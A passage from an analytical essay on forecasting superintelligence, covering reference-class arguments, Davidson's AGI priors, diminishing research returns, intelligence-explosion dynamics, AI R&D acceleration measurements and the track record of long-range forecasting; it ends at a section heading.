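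Both sides seem to be right. Choosing a reference class requires some view of what causes what, so Hanson's outside view depends on an inside view. But a person can also invent a category that feels deep and has never helped anyone predict anything, and Hanson's demand for a track record is a reasonable protection against that.

Hanson was also less rigid than Yudkowsky's complaint suggests. He thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

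Hanson's favorite comparison for that scenario was Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing and linked text. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare this with self-improving AI, because Engelbart's tools did not make their users smarter. The example shows that a team can have the right idea, improve its own tools and still not take off, but it is a single case that Hanson chose.

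Neither Yudkowsky's method nor Hanson's led to a correct prediction of how people would build capable AI. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write it by hand, and Hanson expected it to come from scanned brains.

### How low is a success rate of zero?

taw's 0% sounds final, but a count of zero doesn't justify a probability of zero. The French mathematician Laplace studied a similar problem. He asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same each day, and that before the first sunrise every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next one is then

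(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If 100 prophecies of a new world have all failed, the next has a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. After 1,000 failures, the chance is about 0.1%. taw gave no count, and it is hard to choose one because ten sects that expect the world to end in the same year could count as ten cases or as one.

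A 1% chance of something that would change the whole world is worth attention. The estimate also rises quickly if the reference class contains any successes. If the farming and industrial revolutions belong in it, there are two successes in 102 cases, and the rule gives 3/104, or almost 3%.

It isn't clear that farming and industry belong in the comparison, because taw was counting beliefs that a great change was coming. As far as anyone knows, no hunter predicted farming. Industry is a better candidate. In the 1620s the English philosopher Francis Bacon imagined a society transformed by organized research, and something like it came about. taw answered such examples by saying that the changes were slow and gradual. But Bacon's readers could have applied taw's argument to him and been misled about the next four centuries.

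Prophecies of human extinction raise another difficulty, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a prophet who predicts the end of all intelligent life there, and 300 of the prophets are right. Historians on the other 700 planets will all report that such prophecies have never come true. Their count would be zero whether the prophets were usually wrong or usually right, so by itself it is no evidence that the next prophet is wrong. Some philosophers would add that our being alive is some evidence that the danger has been low. The difficulty applies only to total extinction, because a paradise or a disaster with survivors would have had witnesses. So taw's count of zero is still evidence against the hopeful version of the singularity.

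A forecaster could also use past claims of uniqueness as the reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 exchange on the Extropians' email list, one participant suggested collecting every case in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, then counting how many of those events happened and how soon. Another objected that if no reference class is immediately obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view. That seems too strict, because the list would at least show how often people are wrong when they say "this time is different". But it would probably include claims from both physicists and cranks, and a reader would still have to decide which of them the next claim resembled.

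### Davidson's yearly trials

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is probably the most careful attempt to forecast AI from base rates. Davidson forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into it each year and that nobody had built AGI.

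Laplace's rule works badly for forecasting AGI. It gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed. Anyone who knows how ambitious research usually goes would have started with a much lower probability.

Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose p, the chance of success on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. In Davidson's preferred version, after n failures the chance on the next trial is

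1/(n + 1/p)

When p is 1/300, this is like starting with one success in 300 imaginary trials and adding each real failure as another trial. When p is 1/2, the formula is Laplace's rule again.

To choose p, Davidson used four reference classes and judged how much each could tell him:

| Reference class | Suggested value of p | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
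| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. The class he trusted most is based on 11 successful projects, with a median completion time of 75 years, and he had to allow for the failures missing from that list. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

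With p = 1/300, there had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing every year through 2036 was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which is 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Six more years have passed. If nothing at the end of 2026 meets Davidson's demanding definition, there have been 70 failures and ten trials remain. The last column of the table adds some evidence from outside the model.

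| First-trial chance p | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | The same, after evidence that favors it 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 54% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 16% |

The long record of failure matters less than skeptics often suppose. Someone who starts with a yearly chance of AGI of 1/1000 would lower it only to 1/1070 after seventy years without success. They are doubtful because, before anyone had tried, they already expected AGI to take about a thousand years. Charles Platt's complaint that enthusiasts had been promising AI for thirty years is therefore a good reason to distrust the enthusiasts, but only a weak reason to think AGI is far away.

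Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years, treating each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial. Because the field has been growing quickly, recent years contain many more trials than under the old formula, and the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%. Counting computing power instead gives 15%. His final estimate, made in 2021, was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

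A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, and so no sensible probability to give it. AGI research is indeed not a series of separate yearly attempts. Davidson answered that the choice of this first-trial probability affects the results much more than the assumption of separate trials. He tested a model in which researchers must finish several steps in order, and after about fifty years its yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is a fair defense of the formula, but the forecast still depends on a probability that he admits is highly subjective.

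### How far should later evidence move the forecast?

Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Ruling out AGI by 2025 lowered his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

The evidence he excluded now supports a higher probability, since machines can prove famous theorems. If AGI is going to arrive by 2036, the chance that machines like today's would exist in 2026 might be, say, 60%. If AGI is not going to arrive by then, and may be centuries away, the chance was perhaps only 3%. The evidence is therefore 20 times as likely in the first case, and multiplying the odds of AGI by 2036 by 20 raises its probability from 2.6% to 35%.

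Both percentages are guesses. Someone who thinks machines could prove theorems for decades without learning to do most other work might say 3 to 1, which gives only 7.5%. The size of this factor now matters more than the choice between 1/300 and 1/100, and nobody can get it from a reference class. Estimating it takes an inside-view judgment about how proving theorems relates to other mental work.

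### Sudden jumps

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether progress comes in large lumps or small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in a separate study, which Katja Grace summarized in 2020. The researchers examined 37 technological trends, such as bridge length and explosive power, and found ten events that each clearly produced more progress at once than the earlier pace would have produced in a century.

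Ten jumps in 37 trends is probably more than a random sample would contain, because the researchers picked some trends after hearing that they had jumped. Most of the jumps also changed little outside their own field. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the world's longest bridge span when it opened in 1931, with little effect on life elsewhere. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut the time to send a message from more than a week by ship to hours, but it failed within weeks. So large jumps happen, but a jump in one measure of AI performance would not necessarily transform the economy.

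Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. They are also an example of causal reasoning predicting better than an extended trend when the two disagreed, which Yudkowsky had trouble thinking of in 2008. Anyone who extended the trend in chemical explosives would have missed the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before he knew which element could sustain one, and he saw that it might make enormously powerful bombs possible. He reasoned from a cause to a rough conclusion without predicting a date, as the weak inside view recommends.

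But other people drew the wrong conclusions from the same physics. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity too cheap to meter. He was right that uranium holds a vast amount of energy, but wrong about the price of electricity, which also depends on the cost of building and running power stations.

### Is this the most influential time in history?

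The philosopher William MacAskill used a different kind of outside view in a 2019 essay. Some people who worry about superintelligence believe that the present is the most influential time there will ever be, because what people do now could settle the whole future. MacAskill argued that this claim should start with a very low probability. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10,000 centuries. Before looking at any evidence, we should give each one a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. If people settle other planets and last much longer, the chance is far smaller.

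Toby Ord, another philosopher at Oxford, replied that the starting odds should not be equal. People can affect only those who come after them, so those who live earlier can affect more people. An event that settles the future, such as extinction, can also happen only once, so if each century carries some risk of it, it is more likely to happen early than late. Ord thought something like Laplace's rule would be a better starting point.

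The result then depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each century is a trial, our species, which is about 300,000 years old, has gone 3,000 trials without such an event, and the rule gives the next century a chance of about 1 in 3,000. If each human life is a trial, there have been roughly 117 billion so far, and another 13 billion people may be born in the next hundred years, so the chance is 13/130, or 10%. Laplace's rule has the same fault here as it had with AGI, since it gives the first trial a 50% chance, and it is hard to believe that the first human had an even chance of settling the fate of the species.

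MacAskill's low starting probability is easier to overcome than it looks, because we already know that this century is unusual. If the world economy grew by 3% a year for 10,000 years, output would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁸, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Growth this fast can therefore take up at most about 1% of a million-year history. If the most influential century is likely to fall within a period of fast growth, the chance that it is this century rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

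The argument is also less relevant to superintelligence than it appears, because someone could build a superintelligence this century and a later century could still matter more. MacAskill's prior is a good reason to doubt people who say that everything depends on the next few years, but it doesn't help much in predicting what machines will be able to do in 2040.

### Choosing a class, and knowing when to leave it

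A forecaster can avoid most of the mistakes in these disputes with a few rules:

1. Decide what counts as a success before counting. The Russian Revolution brought the new state that Marxists hoped for but not the classless society, and taw's success rate depends on how one scores it.
2. Choose a class for each question, not for superintelligence as a whole. Early factories may be a good guide to how soon rival firms will copy an AI company's methods. They tell us nothing about how fast a program can copy itself.
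3. Work out the forecast again with a class that an opponent would pick. If it moves from 4% to 6%, the choice hardly matters. If it moves from 1% to 50%, counting cases can't settle the question, and the forecaster needs to argue about causes.
4. Ask whether anyone would have been left to record a success, and whether anyone bothered to record the failures.
5. Treat the result as a starting point and say what evidence would change it.

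It is harder to tell when a case no longer belongs to its class. The best test is to identify what produced the old statistics and check whether it still applies. In the essay example, a student who is only revising a finished draft has good reason to set those statistics aside, because the slow part of the work is done and she can show her roommate the draft. She would have no such evidence if she only felt more motivated this time.

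Davidson's mathematical conjectures are a more recent example. At a chance of 1/170 per year, someone who picked an open conjecture in 2025 should have given it about a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture were both solved in November 2026. Two cases picked afterward are weak evidence of the new rate. But the old rate came from a period when people did all the searching for proofs, and machines did much of it this time. A forecaster who still used 0.6% for 2027 would be relying on conditions that have partly disappeared.

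By the same test, the world economy still belongs to its historical reference class, so past growth remains a sensible guide to 2027, though perhaps not to 2045.

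## Would the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies slow superintelligence too?

Most new technologies have disappointed people who expected sudden change. Engineers usually find each improvement harder than the last, and businesses can take decades to learn how to use a new technology. Some skeptics accept that people may build machines as capable as themselves, but expect these obstacles to make the progress that follows slower and more ordinary than an intelligence explosion.

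### Ideas get harder to find

In the 1998 debate, Hanson pointed out that a one-time gain in intelligence raises output once, without making growth permanently faster. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and everyone becomes 10% more productive overnight. Output jumps by 10% and then goes back to growing at 2%. He also gave examples of intelligence rising without progress speeding up. Average IQ scores rose a lot during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Students learn how to learn, yet extra years of school eventually help less, because teachers teach the most valuable things first.

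The 2% example leaves out researchers. If they also become 10% more productive, they find ideas 10% faster, so growth should rise for a while. It falls back only when the remaining ideas are so much harder to find that they offset the gain.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured the decline in research productivity by comparing the growth that research produced with the effort that went into it. They found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, the country has to double its research effort that often, which means sixteen times as much effort after 52 years.

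The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) uses findings like this to make the fullest recent case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, and disputed only how fast they would improve afterward. He compared research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the rest are shrewder and deeper down. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (in constant prices) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad expected machines to have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

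Thorstad also objected to a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. The model assumes that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, taking computers to have kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. But chip companies kept up the doubling between 1971 and 2014 only by raising their research effort 18-fold. Thorstad seems to be right, which removes the historical support for Bostrom's assumption. His objection doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though, because other models produce one even when improvements get harder.

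### Bottlenecks, physical limits and chess ratings

Whatever improves most slowly would also limit how fast a self-improving machine could progress. The best search methods, for example, may already be close to the best possible, because computer scientists have worked on them for so long. Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build. Thorstad found it implausible that anyone could make all of these processes thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single one that did not improve would hold up the rest.

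Thorstad's main example of physical and financial limits is chips. By 2019 the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He concluded that any way of improving machine intelligence will eventually meet limits like these.

Thorstad also doubted that better hardware makes machines proportionally smarter. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cited a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly.

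The chess result is weaker evidence than it looks because of how chess ratings work. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one that the opponent scores. With a lead of 800 points, the ratio is about a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises in a straight line, its advantage over a fixed opponent grows exponentially. Whether we call this linear or exponential progress depends on the scale we choose, and neither scale measures how much better a machine has become at research. (Even on a single scale the line can bend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a general index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before.)

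Physical limits surely exist, but Thorstad gives no reason to think that they lie close to human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level thought on that much power. Software can also improve without smaller transistors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

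### When would progress feed itself?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that earlier inventions had not led to an explosion because people could not use the gains to improve their own brains. They used the gains from farming, science and computers to build more farms, laboratories and computers, but not larger brains or faster neurons. A machine could rewrite its own program or buy more hardware. It could then use the gain that Hanson described to produce another, and repeat the process.

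Whether such a process grows or dies out depends on the return from each round. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite could split an atom and release more neutrons. If 100 neutrons led to 99 new ones, the reaction would fade. In Fermi's pile, 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. At that rate, the level would have grown about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut the pile down. Fermi had calculated in advance how many layers of uranium the pile would need. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

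The return on AI research depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose software does all the research, and software twice as good does twice as much research in a month. The first doubling in quality takes a year. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work, the improved software finishes it in nine months. If it takes three times as much work, the improved software needs 18 months.

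| Doubling of software quality | Each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Each needs 3 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3rd | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| 4th | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

In the middle column, all the later doublings would in theory fit into four years. In the last column, progress never stops but keeps slowing.

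The dispute over diminishing returns is about whether r, the returns to research effort, is above one. If it is, each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality. The middle column uses an r of 1.7, and the last column uses 0.6.

Research can therefore get much harder without stopping an explosion. Thorstad's own figures for chips are an example. From 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold, even though research productivity fell the whole time. Chip progress didn't explode, because people did the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip didn't double the number of engineers.

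The argument that ideas get harder to find supports Thorstad's case less than his doubt that better technology means proportionally more intelligence. If software twice as good did only slightly more research, the feedback loop would be weak however easy the problems were. How much more research it would do depends on what "twice as good" means. Doubling a program's efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same hardware can run, though it doesn't always double what they achieve. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one more capable researcher is worth.

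### Is AI research above the threshold?

The estimates that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 are less certain than those figures suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives their 90% ranges as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies wholly above one. The researchers who made the estimates had to measure effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Computing power also grew quickly in those years, so they may have attributed gains from faster computing to better ideas. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, and including them would raise r.

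Even with r above one, AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that they can substitute one for the other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. If so, many artificial researchers could make up for a shortage of computers, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully.

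But the largest models were growing too. If a new idea needs a test at nearly full size, progress depends on how many such tests a company can afford, and the price of each one had risen faster than wages. With experiments counted this way, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu thought an explosion from better software alone would then be implausible. They had only 27 observations, and because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024, they had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. Their data can't settle which way of counting is right, but knowing how often small experiments correctly predict what works in large models would help.

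The speed of AI progress also depends on the time between one model and the next. In Fermi's pile, a few neutrons arrived late, which kept the reaction slow enough to control. Without that delay, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, even with each neutron producing the same number of new ones. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that each round of AI improvement probably has some minimum length. If so, progress would speed up as machines took over the work, level off at a very fast but constant rate, and slow down as AI neared the limits of what is possible.

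How much this helps a skeptic depends on the minimum time a round of improvement takes. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more, and that better methods currently double training efficiency about every four and a half months. If each round took three months and doubled the software's quality, progress could become only one and a half times as fast as it is now. If developers could complete a round in a week by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, progress could become almost twenty times as fast.

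A different calculation suggests that AI has not reached the threshold yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own, the productivity gain per point has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs two of the economists, lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last. None of these reasons is supported by overwhelming evidence, and the two economists say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

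Progress can speed up before it reaches that threshold, as long as companies keep adding people and computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that this was probably happening. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but was not confident about that.

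This is the most direct evidence so far, but it has real weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers.

A doubling in speed becomes an explosion only if the pace keeps rising. That will happen if r is above one and machines take over the rest of the research. If r is below one, the speedup will fade as the problems get harder, much as Hanson expected. A single measurement is consistent with both outcomes, so we should learn more from the next year or two of measurements than from the last one.

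### Curves that level off

Theodore Modis would expect any such acceleration to level off in an S-curve, but his own internet forecast shows that it is hard to know when. He fitted a ceiling of about 72% for American use, which now exceeds 90%.

A made-up example shows why this mistake is easy to make. Two technologies each start with one million users, and both would double every year with unlimited room to grow. The market for one is 100 million people and the market for the other is a billion. After three years they have 7.5 million and 7.9 million users, a difference that errors in the data could easily hide, so someone who fits an S-curve to those years is largely guessing where growth will level off. After ten years they have 91 million and 506 million.

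Kurzweil answers that a new curve then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. AI training is a small recent example. Companies trained their models mainly on text from the internet, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. For mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this limit, before the text has run out, by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that work.

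But a replacement doesn't always arrive. People went from horses to trains to jet airliners in little more than a century, and by 1960 the top speed of ordinary travel had risen steeply. Airliners today fly no faster than they did then. The supersonic Concorde was faster, but it stopped flying in 2003. Speeds stopped rising because flying faster cost more than most passengers would pay, not because of physics or a lack of ideas.

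Alexander Chislenko, another commentator in the 1998 debate, suspected that the way people choose which curve to look at misleads them. They had been excited about population, then energy use, then space travel, and each had slowed down. By 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. That is a good reason to be suspicious of any single curve, but the pattern also fits Kurzweil's picture, in which something new is always growing fast.

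### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More's main objection in 1998 was that a superintelligence, once built, would still need money and the cooperation of people, companies and machines, most of which would work at their usual speed. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," in which superintelligence would speed up the whole economy a little at first, and more as superintelligences became common.

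His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades, but their productivity had only recently begun to improve noticeably, after they reorganized their work around the machines.

Factories had been just as slow to adopt electricity, as the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in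 the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. That usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money.

A capable enough superintelligence might shorten this process because, unlike a motor, it could plan the factory's whole reorganization, train the managers, and start a new company if the old ones moved too slowly. It would still need permits, buildings and customers who trusted it. More's argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, power grids and housing, and weakest for work that a company can do entirely on its own computers.

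### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor updated this argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" didn't mean unimportant. They distinguished inventing better AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of adopting those products and reorganizing work. Better methods can arrive quickly while the rest takes decades. They expected adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

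In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied that many people were already using chatbots for serious professional work without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. That is a fair point about individuals, but a doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot still works in the same building and sees patients at about the same rate.

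The two camps later wrote that they both expected AI to remain a normal technology until someone builds a much more capable general system, and that neither thought such a system would be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether it will arrive soon, which we can't learn from the history of electric motors.

By late 2026, most businesses were behaving much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. *Fortune* reported in December that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, so machines have not replaced workers on a large scale, although a low rate could hide slower hiring or lower pay in particular jobs.

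Businesses have still adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors, with a quarter using it within four years of ChatGPT's appearance. But the comparison overstates the difference, because a company that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts as using AI, whereas a factory had to buy and install a motor before it added anything to the electrical share.

AI companies' sales have grown much faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November.

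Growth like that can't last long unless the economy becomes very different from today's. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter equals about 0.2% of US output, and two more years of tenfold annual growth would bring it to about 20%. Growth may already be slowing, because revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

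The slow and fast figures can both be accurate if a few customers use AI very heavily while most businesses barely use it. The heaviest users include the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August.

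These are the companies' own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. A machine could write nearly all the code while people still made the most important decisions. The 26% figure is more informative because it covers whole pieces of work, but it also means about three-quarters of them still needed closer human involvement.

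An intelligence explosion depends far more on adoption inside a handful of AI companies than on adoption by everyone else. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that machines take over, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and is something the AI companies understand better than anyone. These companies don't have to persuade a hospital board or rebuild a factory before using a new model. The forty years that factories needed are therefore a poor guide to how soon machines could take over AI research, though the results may take about that long to reach construction sites.

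Slow adoption by other businesses could still hold back AI research by limiting its funding. AI companies are buying computers because they expect customers to pay for what the computers produce. If most businesses keep seeing no effect on their profits, investors may stop paying for larger machines before AI can do the research alone. A company whose software was already improving itself would depend less on new machines, but it would still have to pay for electricity.

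## How far ahead can anyone forecast, and how have AI forecasts done?

Investors who pay for larger AI machines are guessing what customers will want in a few years, and people who argue about the singularity are guessing much further ahead. Psychologists have measured how accurate such guesses are, mostly with questions about elections, wars and economies.

### Experts and chimpanzees

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. He recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and over about twenty years he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them. One question was whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. The answers to each question covered every possible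 outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock could calculate how random guessing would score.

On average, the experts predicted about as well as the chimpanzee. The Long Now Foundation, where Tetlock spoke about the results in 2007, sums them up as showing that pundits do no better than that, but the experts fell into two groups. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea, did no better than chance, while those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, did somewhat better. Neither group beat simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

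Accuracy also fell for questions about the more distant future. The questions covered one to 25 years, but when Tetlock published his book in 2005, he could score very few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year forecasts. He later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than this claim had led him to expect.

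In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. So expertise can still help people forecast decades ahead, at least in a subject where little changes from year to year, but few people expect a world with superintelligence to change that slowly.

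Tetlock's next project took part in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held between 2011 and 2015. The project identified a small group of "superforecasters", amateurs and professionals who consistently beat nearly everyone else. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But most of the tournament's questions looked only one to six months ahead. On the longest ones, which closed after about a year, superforecasters were about as accurate as they were at four months. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with their accuracy fading slowly over longer periods, but nobody has tested that.

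### Scoring something that happens once

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. He searched for old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found very few collections he could learn from. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which a chess computer either satisfies or doesn't, depending on the reader. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. A person who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. (Armstrong and Sotala met similar trouble when they had to turn each prediction about AI into a single year.)

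Some of the old forecasts were precise and fairly good. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Another, from 1972, expected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Both quantities change slowly, so a forecaster could get close by extending the existing trend. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody has good enough records to say how well long-range forecasting works.

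Even precise probabilities are hard to score when the event is rare, because it takes many events to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The second person scores better, with a penalty of 0.0001 against 0.01, but the first may have been right, because things with a 10% chance usually don't happen. The evidence would favor the second person by 20 to 1 only after 32 independent questions like this one had all passed without a catastrophe, and human extinction is a single question.

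### The 2022 tournament

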